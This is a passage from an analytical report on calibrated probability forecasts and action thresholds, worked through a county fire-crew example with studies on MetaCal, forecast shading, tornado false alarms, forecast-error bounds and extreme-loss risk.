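| 25 | 95% | 85% | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |
| All 100 | | | 0.0675 | 0.1275 |

The ten patients whose risk the model understated make up more than half of the ECC. But the errors may not affect any decision. If a missed cancer is five times as bad as needless treatment, and correct decisions do no harm, doctors should treat at a risk of one in six, or about 17%. The first group's forecast and actual rate are both below that level, and those of the other groups are all above it.

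The ECC can differ greatly from the cost of decisions, as the county's forecasters show. Compared with perfect foresight, a miss costs the county nine times as much as a false alarm, so an analyst might weight underprediction nine to one. The low forecaster's ECC is then 9 × 0.0319, or 0.287, and the high forecaster's is 0.036. The low forecaster's ECC is about eight times as high, but it adds only 1.5 times as much to the county's costs (1,200 compared with 800). Like the ECE, the ECC counts errors that never change a decision, and with this weighting it multiplies the underpredictions among them by nine.

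#### MetaCal

The paper's main method, MetaCal, produces forecasts that already reflect the unequal costs. It works in three steps:

1. Draw many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and train a model on each. Every case in the training data then has many estimated probabilities, one from each model.
2. Sort each case's estimates from lowest to highest and keep the one at position Cᵤ/(Cᵤ + Cₒ). With 100 models and a cost ratio of five to one, this is the 84th lowest.
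3. Train a final model to predict the chosen estimates from the original data, and use it for new cases.

The position in the second step minimises the average cost if the estimates represent the plausible values of the true risk. At that point, raising the forecast slightly would add as much expected cost from overprediction as it would save from underprediction. Users only need to know the ratio of the two costs, not the amounts.

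The paper reports tests of MetaCal on five public datasets, with each test repeated on 100 random splits of the data. The tests weighted underprediction five times as heavily as overprediction. The table gives the average ECC for a single decision tree and for a random forest, which combines many trees.

| Event predicted | Tree, uncorrected | Tree, MetaCal | Forest, uncorrected | Forest, MetaCal |
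|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.082 | 0.058 | 0.128 | 0.060 |
| Abnormal fetal state | 0.084 | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.054 |
| Customer leaving | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| Credit card default | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.125 |
| Customer opening a deposit | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.124 | 0.033 |

MetaCal lowered the ECC in nine of the ten comparisons, and its results varied less from split to split than those of the other methods. In the tenth, which used a random forest to predict credit card defaults, it doubled the ECC. If those errors were all overprediction, as one might expect from a method designed to pick a high estimate, the forecasts were 12.5 percentage points too high on average.

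Simpler methods sometimes did as well as MetaCal or better. The paper also tested versions of Platt and temperature scaling with parameters chosen to minimise the ECC, and on the random forests the Platt version roughly matched MetaCal for four of the datasets. In a further test on film reviews, ordinary Platt scaling had a lower ECC than MetaCal (0.034 against 0.047).

Isotonic regression did very badly with the single trees, raising the ECC for credit card defaults from 0.010 to 0.450. The researchers take this as evidence that a correction that ignores unequal costs can be worse than no correction. A more likely explanation is that they fitted isotonic regression to the same data as the trees. They describe setting aside separate data only for the scaling methods, and a tree can nearly memorise the data it learns from.

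These tests also can't show whether MetaCal improves decisions, because they measure the ECC, which MetaCal was designed to reduce. The paper leaves the effect on decisions at a fixed threshold to future research.

### Counting the costs twice

The county's 10% threshold already reflects the high cost of a missed fire, so a forecaster who also raises the probabilities to account for that cost counts it twice. For example, if a calibrated forecaster multiplies the odds of every forecast by nine, 2% becomes 16%, 8% becomes 44% and 15% becomes 61%.

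| Forecast | Threshold | Where the unequal costs enter | Days deployed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | Nowhere | 30 | 12,800 |
| Honest | 10% | Threshold | 200 | 9,600 |
| Odds multiplied by nine | 50% | Forecast | 200 | 9,600 |
| Odds multiplied by nine | 10% | Both | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Accounting for the costs in the forecast works as well as accounting for them in the threshold, as long as the threshold goes back to 50%. Accounting for them in both makes the chief deploy whenever the true risk is above 1.2%, which is every day, and this costs more than never deploying.

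MetaCal can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 100 models estimate the risk for one day, with an average of 8%, and the 90th lowest estimate is 12%. With costs of nine to one, MetaCal would report about 12%, and a chief with a 10% threshold would deploy. But if the average is the best estimate of the risk, the expected loss from staying at home is 8% of $200,000, or $16,000, however much the models disagree. That is less than the $20,000 cost of sending the crews. A service may have reason to adjust its threshold for expected forecast error, but that is a separate adjustment that doesn't change the probability.

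Calibrated probabilities also let services with different costs share a forecast. Suppose a neighbouring county has the same fires but pays $50,000 a day for crews, so its threshold is 25%. With calibrated forecasts, its total cost would be $13.2 million. With the first county's forecasts, whose odds are multiplied by nine, it would deploy on 400 days and pay $22.4 million, again more than if it never deployed. Flores and colleagues make the same case for medicine. A hospital's costs may differ from those the model's developers assumed, but if the probabilities are calibrated, doctors can change the threshold without changing the model.

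### When shading can be defended

Raising or lowering a probability to influence a decision is sometimes called shading. The case for it is strongest when people act on the number but the forecaster can't change their threshold. Suppose residents below a canyon ignore any fire risk below 50%, although packing the car would be worthwhile at 10%. Multiplying the odds by nine would get them to pack at the right time. Similarly, if a national rule releases money for crews only at 20% and the right threshold for the county is 10%, multiplying the odds by 2.25 would release the money when the county needs it.

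A shaded forecast can mislead other people who use the same number. A hospital planning its staffing from it would expect far too many fires, and residents who discovered the exaggeration would have good reason to discount the next forecast. It is usually better to publish the unshaded probability with separate advice, such as "pack now and be ready to leave." Shading makes more sense when no one else sees the number, as in software whose alarm threshold is fixed at 50%.

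The ECC is also more reasonable when people respond gradually. A patient who hears 45% instead of 60% may wait a little longer before asking for more tests, and one who hears 30% may wait longer still, so the harm could grow with the size of the error. Even then, a forecaster who knows the risk is 60% should say 60%, because the ECC is zero when forecasts match the true risks. The unequal harms of false alarms and missed events justify a higher figure only when the forecaster is unsure of the risk.

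### Do human forecasters shade?

A service that wants honest probabilities also has to consider whether its forecasters have already deliberately raised or lowered them. The best-known suspected case is the "wet bias" in American broadcast forecasts, which are said to overstate the chance of rain because viewers mind unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) checked forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. Someone who acts when the chance of rain is above 10%, and who took the 20% forecasts literally, would have acted every time, even though the actual rate was too low to justify it.

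The bias may have had little to do with viewers' feelings. Bickel and Kim point out that the channel's forecasters didn't set the probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software adjusted the probability to match. That could have raised low probabilities even if nobody meant to exaggerate. The forecasters also seem to have improved the forecasts overall, since calibration was much worse for forecasts more than six days ahead, where they rarely intervened.

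Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) found a much weaker bias in a larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, which used almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were on average 3.2 percentage points too high in the cooler months and 0.6 points too high in the warmer ones. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low. A general wish to protect viewers from surprise rain would not explain that pattern.

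The National Weather Service's next-day forecasts were 1.7 percentage points too low in the cooler months and 3 points too low in the warmer ones. Some of this error may come from the way the Service published its forecasts. Its website didn't show chances of 0% and seldom showed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, though some may have stood for 10%.

Experiments provide better evidence about motive, because researchers can change the severity of an event while keeping its probability the same. In *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009), Harris, Corner and Hahn found that even people given a clear picture of the probability judged an event more likely when its consequences were very bad than when they were fairly neutral. The researchers explained this by asymmetric loss, an idea Weber had developed in *From subjective probabilities to decision weights*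 (1994). On this account, people lean towards a higher figure when underestimating a danger would do more harm than overestimating it. These laboratory judgments don't show how much trained forecasters shade their forecasts.

Meteorologists may do something similar. In the New South Wales comparison, the rain forecasts they edited were too high, while the automated ones were too low. Fear of missing heavy rain could explain why the edited forecasts were too high, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A fire chief can recalibrate forecasts in the same way whatever caused the bias. But a forecaster who learns that the county now lowers every figure may start to exaggerate more, and the old correction would then be too small. The chief should tell forecasters that the threshold already allows for the cost of a missed fire, and judge them by a proper score so that they have no reason to exaggerate.

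## Whether false alarms weaken later responses

The cost rule counts only the $20,000 the county spends on each false alarm, but many forecasters and emergency managers fear that false alarms also weaken later responses. Residents who pack their cars for a false alarm may ignore the next alert, and crews repeatedly called in when nothing happens may turn up late or prepare less carefully. If so, each false alarm makes later warnings less useful, and the service should act less often than C/L implies.

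The effect would have to be fairly large to change the county's decisions. The chief should stop deploying on days with a 15% risk only if a false alarm costs almost $32,000, and nearly $12,000 of that would have to be lasting harm. An average deployment saves the county a net $31,000, so a false alarm would have to weaken the response by, for example, about 4% at each of the next ten deployments.

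### When people stop responding

Roulston and Smith add the villagers' patience to the cost-loss rule. Let q be the compliance rate, the chance that people act on a warning. If the probability of the event is p, the expected cost after a warning is

qC + (1 − q)pL.

The first term is the cost of acting, and the second is the expected loss when people ignore the warning. Without a warning the expected cost is pL, so a warning saves q(pL − C). If the forecaster warns whenever p reaches a threshold w, the average saving is

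q(w) × ∫ (pL − C) r(p) dp, for p from w to 1,

where r(p) describes how often the forecaster gives each probability.

If compliance never changes, the best threshold is still C/L. But a higher threshold w lowers the false alarm ratio, so Roulston and Smith assume that it also raises compliance. Raising the threshold slightly above C/L then loses almost nothing from the dropped warnings, because acting and not acting have the same expected cost at C/L, and it makes the remaining warnings more valuable because more people heed them. The best threshold is therefore above C/L, at the point where dropping more warnings would lose as much as the extra compliance gains.

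In their simplest case, the forecaster gives every probability equally often and compliance equals the threshold, so that 30% of people respond if warnings start at 30%. Writing c for C/L, the average cost as a share of L is

J = 1/2 + wc(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2,

which is lowest when

w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3.

With a cost-loss ratio of 10%, the best threshold is 59%. This result is extreme because it depends on an extreme assumption, which implies that nine people in ten would ignore every warning if the forecaster used a 10% threshold.

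Roulston and Smith then model compliance as w^λ, where a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms and λ = 0 means everyone always complies. Raising the threshold helps most when acting costs little compared with the loss, confident forecasts are fairly common, and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ around 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. With a ratio of 10%, the largest possible cut is about 30%, and with a ratio of 50%, raising the threshold saves little.

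The gain is also small, under 5%, when events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because they respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come. In this model, the UK Met Office's 60% threshold for severe weather would be best only for a public roughly that intolerant, so it would have saved little even if it was the right threshold.

The county can apply the same reasoning to its own figures. Suppose its extra crews are off-duty firefighters who may decline to come, and that the cost and benefit of a deployment both fall in proportion to the share who decline. The table shows how much the county would save compared with never deploying, in thousands of dollars.

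| Threshold | Call-ins followed by a severe fire | Saving if everyone comes | Saving if half always come | Saving if response matches the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 17% | 5,400 | 3,150 | 900 |
| 10% | 26% | 6,200 | 3,890 | 1,580 |
| 30% | 41% | 5,000 | 3,530 | 2,060 |
| 60% | 60% | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,800 |

In the last column, the share of firefighters who come equals the share of call-ins that were followed by a severe fire, and the best threshold rises to 30%. In the column before it, half of the firefighters always come and the other half come at that rate, and the best threshold is still 10%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 30% lowers the county's total cost only if it increases the share who come by more than 24%, for example from 60% to 75%. Even in the last column, this change lowers the total cost by only about 3%.

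The model leaves out the possibility that misses may damage trust too, which would count against a higher threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 30% would increase the county's misses from 28 to 46. Roulston and Smith also concede that the link between threshold and compliance is poorly understood. It may depend on what the neighbours do and how many false alarms people have had recently.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

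About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so any cry-wolf effect should show up there. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and the length of the warning. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

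These are large effects on the outcome that matters most, but Simmons and Sutter couldn't observe whether people ignored the warnings. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons missing from their data.

Forecasters had meanwhile adopted a higher threshold for warnings, which reduced false alarms but left more tornadoes without a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. If he is wrong about the cry-wolf effect, the only benefit of the higher threshold is that people take shelter unnecessarily less often.

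In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues studied trust, which is supposed to connect false alarms with behaviour. They linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond in future. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actions, but the result for missed tornadoes supports the objection to Roulston and Smith's model.

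Two surveys asked people what they had done and reached opposite conclusions. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within a few weeks of 17 storms or warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states online.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
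|---|---|---|
| Odds of taking protective action if the county's actual ratio is 10 points higher | 18% lower | 3% to 6% higher, which could be chance |
| Effect of perceiving more false alarms | None detected | Slightly more protective action |

Trainor and colleagues found an even stronger link with taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing. But their data included only 17 false alarm ratios, one for each place. Any other difference between those places, such as how violent the storm was, could have produced the pattern, so the evidence is much weaker than one would expect from 804 interviews. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

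Lim and colleagues compared far more counties. Their reported figures are compatible with anything from about 6% lower odds to 15% higher odds for each 10 points, which excludes an effect as large as the one in the telephone survey. However, their counties averaged only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one more tornado would have moved a county's ratio by about 8 points. This chance variation would hide part of a real effect. Respondents also had to remember what they had done, possibly long after the event.

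*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) cites field research by Baker in which most people who had evacuated needlessly for hurricanes said they would evacuate again. A cry-wolf effect remains possible, but the studies together don't show one large and consistent enough to justify doubling or tripling a threshold.

### What people count as a false alarm

In the southeastern survey, residents' impressions of false alarms had almost no correlation with the official false alarm ratio in their counties. Their average answer was 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the official ratio averaged about 88%.

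Lim and colleagues conclude that residents think warnings are more accurate than they are. They may be right, but they asked residents how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings turned out to be false. Someone who has had a dozen false alarms in five years could reasonably call them infrequent, even if no warning was ever followed by a tornado. Trainor and colleagues also asked about frequency, and 65% of their respondents chose 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. To tell whether false alarms are changing behaviour, a service therefore has to look at what people do after the next warning rather than ask how many false alarms they remember.

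People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and 7% described a siren test or malfunction. Only people who define a false alarm as a warning issued without good reason are likely to blame the forecaster for one.

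Officially, a tornado warning is a false alarm unless a tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force, so a warning is still counted as false if the tornado crosses the next county instead. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, argue that figures based on this definition misrepresent both the number of real false alarms and the skill of forecasters. A family that watches a funnel cloud pass five miles away has had a close call, and may trust the next warning more.

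The term "near miss" adds to the confusion. Some of the public use it for a warned tornado that weakens or changes direction. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, it means an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but didn't. The first kind supports the decision to warn, while the second, such as an unwarned tornado that hits an empty field, suggests that forecasters should have issued a warning.

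The briefing note also says that people usually respond as well as before if they understand why a false alarm happened. The county could therefore record what did happen on the days of its 149 false alarms, as well as "no severe fire". On some of those days the wind will have brought down power lines, or the extra crews will have put out a small fire. The chief can tell people this the next morning.

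### Twenty alerts in one evening

On 9 June 2026, severe thunderstorms crossed the Canadian province of Manitoba. The mayor of Winnipeg said he had received "no less than 20" alerts that evening (Sanders, 2026, *Alerts aplenty*). The phone company Telus later reported that it had received 133 requests to send alerts in Manitoba over about 13 hours. Most repeated the same information, and its system suppressed them, but 17 went out in Winnipeg (Abas, 2026, *Rogers, Telus deny blame for June twister alert barrage*).

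The danger was real. Abas (2026), in *Two tornadoes confirmed in Manitoba during Tuesday's storm*, reported that Environment Canada, the federal weather agency, confirmed two tornadoes within two days. Both were outside Winnipeg. Modjeski (2026), in *Winnipeg under tornado alert*, wrote that the city was under a red tornado alert shortly before 7 p.m., while the worst of the storm was hitting areas southeast of it.

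The 20 messages that night don't mean that forecasters overestimated the risk 20 times, although a resident might remember them as 20 false alarms. If a phone repeats one warning, the forecaster has made only one decision, so a higher probability threshold won't help and the duplicates have to be stopped. *CRTC looking into high number of cellphone tornado alerts in Manitoba* (Kitching, 2026) reports that Canada's telecom regulator has asked the alert system's operator and three phone companies for the root causes.

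A warning can also cover too large an area. Suppose a forecaster is always right that a tornado will hit one of ten districts, and warns all ten. If the districts are equally likely to be hit, residents of each will get an average of nine false alarms for every tornado. Environment Canada planned to switch in August from region-wide alerts to outlines that meteorologists draw around a storm's expected path (Abas, 2026, *Environment Canada upgrade expected to improve dangerous weather warnings*). This should spare people outside the path false alarms, but it won't by itself stop a phone from repeating the same alert.

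Overforecasting is a separate fault, and an analyst can't detect it from one evening. To check for it, the analyst would have to count each warning once, however many times it appeared on people's phones.

### Stating the probability

A warning without a probability sounds certain, so people may take a false alarm as proof that the forecaster was wrong. Someone told that an event has a 15% chance of happening has no reason to be surprised when it doesn't. Roulston and Smith therefore want forecasters to publish only probabilities and leave the decision to users.

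LeClerc tested whether stating the probability works better than raising the threshold. Students played road managers on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. Some groups received computer advice to salt at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and half of these groups also saw the probability of freezing. The results below cover the roughly 320 students who received advice. The two cost columns show the average expected cost of a night's decision.

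| Advice to salt at | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who saw only the advice did better with a 30% threshold than with a 20% one, as Roulston and Smith's model predicts, but the gain was only $16 a night. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold saved $59. Students followed the advice about equally closely at 20% and 30%, and less closely at 10% and 40%. At 40% the advice missed most of the freezes, which is another sign that misses, like false alarms, can make people less likely to follow advice.

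LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) published the experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. The experiment is a limited test of the cry-wolf effect because its false alarm ratio varied only from 53% to 68%, while the county's thresholds produce ratios from 40% to 83%. Stating the probability raised the students' average trust rating from 2.5 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, which is still low.

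Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a larger benefit in one situation. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The probability of the loss varied from round to round and averaged one half. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so a player without a forecast, like the county without one, did best never to pay.

| What players saw | Protected when they should have | Took the risk when they should have |
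|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Advice without a probability worked well when it told players to do what they would have done anyway, but much less well when it told them to pay. The researchers attributed this to the cry-wolf effect. Each earlier wrong forecast, whether a false alarm or a missed event, lowered the odds that players would depart from their usual choice to follow a later forecast. The researchers estimated that the odds fell by about 9% per wrong forecast with advice only and about 5% when players could see the probability.

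In a follow-up with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained how the advice compared the cost with the expected loss. The explanation was a poor substitute for the probability. A chief who briefs crews on cost-loss ratios in spring should therefore still tell them the day's probability each time they come in.

### From residents to crews

People who respond to alarms as part of a task are a better guide to how crews behave than householders are. In research that LeClerc reviews, Getty and colleagues found that people reacted more slowly to alarms that were less often right, and a study of maritime students had similar results. Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin found that drivers complied more with warning systems that gave fewer false alarms, and that people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. Bliss and Dunn observed probability matching, the behaviour in the last column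 of the county's table, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right.

The effect is probably weaker in fire crews than in these volunteers, because the chief can order crews in and pays them for the shift, and they know what a severe fire can do. The county's false alarms also come about once a week on average, while the volunteers saw them every few minutes on a screen. If false alarms affect crews, the first signs may be slower preparation and fewer people offering to work overtime, rather than outright refusal to come.

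The county can look for those signs by recording how many people accept each call and how long they take to be ready, then comparing call-ins that follow several false alarms with those that follow a severe fire. Fatigue complicates the comparison, because false alarms come close together in long dry spells, when crews have also worked the most extra shifts. If tired crews are the problem, telling them the probability won't help, and the chief will need to rotate them.

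## Allowing for forecast error and very large losses

Acting when the forecast probability reaches C/L gives the lowest average cost if the probabilities are right. A service may have reason to use a different threshold if it expects forecast errors it can't correct, or if it fears one ruinous season more than a slightly higher average cost. For a service with a low threshold, both are reasons to act at a lower probability, but poor compliance after false alarms is a reason to act at a higher one.

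### Errors of unknown direction

Recalibration requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, which a county with a new forecasting model doesn't have. The chief may know only that any forecast could be wrong by up to some amount α, in either direction. Rothblum and Yona use minimax regret to choose a threshold from that limit alone. For each possible threshold, they find the largest regret that errors within the limit could cause, then choose the threshold for which this regret is smallest.

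Let t be C/L and j the threshold the service uses. If the forecast is just below j, the service keeps the crews at home when the true risk could be as high as j + α, for a regret of (j + α − t)L. If the forecast is j, the service brings them in when the true risk could be as low as j − α, for a regret of (t − j + α)L. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, which happens at j = t. The service therefore usually has no reason to move the threshold away from t if it doesn't know the direction of the forecast errors.

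The exception arises because a risk can't be below zero. If j is less than α, the regret from a needless deployment is at most tL. Setting (j + α − t)L equal to tL gives j = 2t − α. Since a risk can't exceed 100% either, a similar adjustment applies at the top, and the full rule is:

- 0 if t is below α/2
- 2t − α if t is between α/2 and α
- t if t is between α and 1 − α
- 2t − (1 − α) if t is between 1 − α and 1 − α/2
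- 1 if t is higher still.

If the forecast can be off by up to 4 points, the county's threshold stays at 10%. If it can be off by up to 15 points, the threshold falls to 2 × 10% − 15%, or 5%, which reduces the largest possible regret from $30,000 a day to $20,000. If it can be off by 20 points or more, the county would deploy every day.

*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2021) proves that a doctor who knows only the range in which a patient's risk lies minimises the maximum regret by treating when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. For the crews, an 8% forecast that could be wrong by 4 points means a risk of 4% to 12%, with a midpoint of 8%, so they stay at home. If it could be wrong by 15 points, the range is 0 to 23% and the midpoint is 11.5%, so they come in. The midpoint differs from the forecast only when the error would take the range below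 0 or above 100%. A dam operator who acts at 1% would have to lower the threshold to 0.5% for errors of just 1.5 points, while a service with a threshold of 40% could ignore errors of up to 40 points.

Manski also shows that deciding at random whether to act can reduce the maximum regret further, although few chiefs would want to defend that policy after a fire. If the risk is somewhere between 0 and 23%, calling in the crews with a probability of 57% would lower the county's largest expected regret from $20,000 to about $11,300.

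### What the lower threshold costs

The next table shows what would happen if the county lowered its threshold to 5%. Total costs are in thousands of dollars.

| Forecaster | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| High | 10,400 | 10,400 |
| Low | 10,800 | 9,600 |

The lower threshold saves 1,200 if the forecasts are like the low forecaster's, and wastes 800 if the forecasts are accurate. Even the saving is partly luck, because the low forecaster's 15-point error never changes a decision, and the error that does change one is only 7 points. A chief who used 7 points as the limit would have left the threshold at 10%. The limit should be based on errors near the threshold, but it will then often be too small to change the threshold.

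A modest record of past forecasts also weakens the case for adjusting. After 1,000 days of calibrated forecasts, the plausible range for the risk on days with an 8% forecast is about 5% to 13%. The midpoint of that range is 9%, so the crews should stay at home.

Sometimes the chief has no record but has an opinion about which errors are likely. Manski finds it appealing to average over the possibilities when there is a credible basis for their probabilities. Suppose similar models have underestimated the risk in new districts, and the chief thinks there is a three-in-four chance that an 8% forecast is right and a one-in-four chance that the true probability is 20%. The average is 11%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the crews should come in. Averaging corrects the probability and leaves the threshold unchanged.

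### The test on brain-injury patients

Rothblum and Yona tested their approach on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a model of the risk of death to a random 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model was well calibrated overall and useful for treatment thresholds between 10% and 40%.

Most of the tests used a second version of the rule, which assumes a limit on the expected calibration error (ECE) rather than on the largest error. At the county's costs, an ECE limit of 0.10 leaves the threshold at 10%, but with a limit just over 0.11 the county would deploy every day.

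The researchers chose the version based on expected calibration error (ECE) because the version based on the largest error did badly. They compared the two over 100 random splits of the data, giving each version the model's actual error on the test patients. The ECE version improved decisions slightly, while the other often made them worse. The largest errors came from the few patients at high risk, but the rule changed decisions at low thresholds, where the model was useful. The county would make the same mistake if it set its threshold according to errors on its most dangerous days.

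They then trained the model on 20% to 80% of the patients and assumed an ECE of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The adjusted thresholds led to better decisions than the usual ones when there were few training patients, but when there were many, assuming a large error lost much of the model's benefit. These results are averages over treatment thresholds from 0 to 1, so they are of little use for judging any one service.

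The last test used patients who had suffered hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or on admission. The model had no information about hypoxia and was much less well calibrated for these patients. At some thresholds, following it was worse than having no model. Assuming an ECE of 0.2 almost eliminated this harm. But with that assumption, the rule ignores the model's predictions, and so avoids its errors, when the usual threshold is below about 17% or above about 83%. It treats everyone in the first case and no one in the second.

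A fire service could face a similar problem if a forecast is calibrated for the whole county but not for one canyon with little history. Rothblum and Yona focus on this kind of case in the published version of their paper, where they assume that decision makers know only a limit on the error within each subgroup.

### When the forecasts are right on average

Another result suggests that many services can keep their threshold unchanged. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies decision makers who want to maximize total benefit in the worst case, rather than minimize regret. It proves that if the forecasts are decision-calibrated, meaning right on average both above and below the threshold, acting on them as stated has a worst case at least as good as that of any other rule based on them.

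Decision calibration doesn't guarantee the lowest cost. A forecaster could say 12% on days when the risk is 8% and understate the higher risks by enough to keep the average forecast correct. The county would still waste $800,000, but a chief who knew only the two averages would have no safer rule to follow.

If a service has checked only the averages of wider groups of forecasts, the safest response is to treat every forecast in a group as the group's average. This can be expensive. If one group covered forecasts from 5% to 20% and averaged just above 10%, the county would also deploy on days with an 8% forecast.

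Kiyani and colleagues also compared the cautious rule with following the forecasts in two tests with invented payoffs, one about capacity for a bike-sharing scheme and the other about investing in housing. The forecasts met a weaker condition than the one above. On ordinary data, the cautious rule earned 2% less in the first test and 4% less in the second. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt people who trusted the forecasts, it earned 5% and 7% more.

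### Fear of a ruinous season

Even with perfect calibration, the policy with the lowest average cost can leave a service exposed to an occasional terrible season. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, therefore studies the whole distribution of losses over n days. Let s be the base rate, H the share of events that the service acts on, and F the false alarm rate. The average total loss is

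nsL − ns(L − C)H + n(1 − s)CF.

The first term is the loss if the service never acts, the second is what it saves by catching events, and the third is what it spends on false alarms. If w is the probability of a warning on any day and m the probability of a miss, the variance of the total is

n[C²w(1 − w) + L²m(1 − m) − 2CLwm].

Because the formula squares C and L, misses contribute far more to the variance than deployments do. Acting every day costs the most in most cases, but its cost has no variance because the service pays exactly nC.

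In Stephenson's example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30, protection costs a tenth of the loss, and the forecasts discriminate moderately well. He measures large losses by value-at-risk, here the 30-day total that losses exceed in only one month in 100. The average loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08, but value-at-risk is lowest at 0.23.

The 0.23 comes from treating total losses as normally distributed, but with about one event a month they are lumpy and skewed. The table includes an exact calculation for the same example, in units of L.

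| False alarm rate | Events caught | Average loss | One-in-100 month, normal approximation | One-in-100 month, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never act) | 0% | 1.00 | 3.29 | 4.0 |
| 0.08 | 47% | 0.81 | 2.52 | 3.2 |
| 0.15 | 64% | 0.86 | 2.31 | 2.7 |
| 0.23 | 75% | 0.99 | 2.25 | 2.8 |
| 1 (always act) | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

Moving from 0.08 to 0.23 gives up nearly all the average saving from having a forecast. Stopping at 0.15 gives up only about a quarter of the saving and protects about as well against a terrible month. Rates of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.23 correspond to action thresholds of about 10%, 6% and 3.5%. A service that fears large losses may therefore have good reason to lower its threshold, but by less than Stephenson's figure implies.

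### Very rare events

A forecast beats never acting only if events follow more than a share C/L of its warnings. The service can therefore issue at most H divided by C/L warnings per event, where H is the share of events the forecast catches. If C/L is 10% and the forecast catches half the events, the limit is five warnings per event. Stephenson notes that forecasts typically catch a smaller share of events as the events become more extreme. If that share fell to 2%, the limit would be one warning for every five events.

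Minimising average loss therefore means warning less often than events occur, but only when events are extremely rare. In Stephenson's example, the policy with the lowest average loss still issues about three warnings per event. The result would not apply to a forecast that continued to detect half of even the most extreme floods.

Rarity also makes losses less predictable. Without warnings, the standard deviation of a season's total loss, divided by its average, is roughly one over the square root of the number of events expected that season. If a service expects one event in a season, the standard deviation is about equal to the average. If it expects one event in 100 seasons, the standard deviation is about ten times the average. Minimizing average cost therefore leads to the fewest warnings for the rarest disasters, where fear of ruin has the most influence on the decision.

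### The county's worst seasons

Suppose the county's budget has to cover each 100-day season separately, and each season has a tenth as many days at each level of risk as the full record. Deploying only when the risk is 10% or more costs $960,000 in an average season and about $1.8 million in the worst season in 100. Also deploying on the 8% days raises the average to $1.04 million but lowers the one-in-100 cost to about $1.6 million. Over all 1,000 days, the two policies have nearly the same one-in-100 cost, about $12 million, because good and bad seasons largely offset each other. A county that can spread its losses over ten seasons therefore has little reason to lower its threshold.

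The protection is expensive even for a single season. The county would pay an extra $80,000 a season on average to reduce the one-in-100 total by $200,000. A reserve fund or insurance might provide the same protection for less.

Like Stephenson's, these figures are based on the assumption that days are independent. He also assumes a constant base rate, and acknowledges that real hazards such as heatwaves come in runs, which generally increases the variance. A forecasting model that omits the effect of a drought may err in the same direction for months. One missed fire may also make the next more damaging, for example by exhausting crews or destroying equipment. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* finds that the value of forecasts is highly sensitive to assumptions about losses that build up this way. A service that expects its misses to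 cluster has a stronger case for a lower threshold than the county's figures indicate.

### Putting a number on caution

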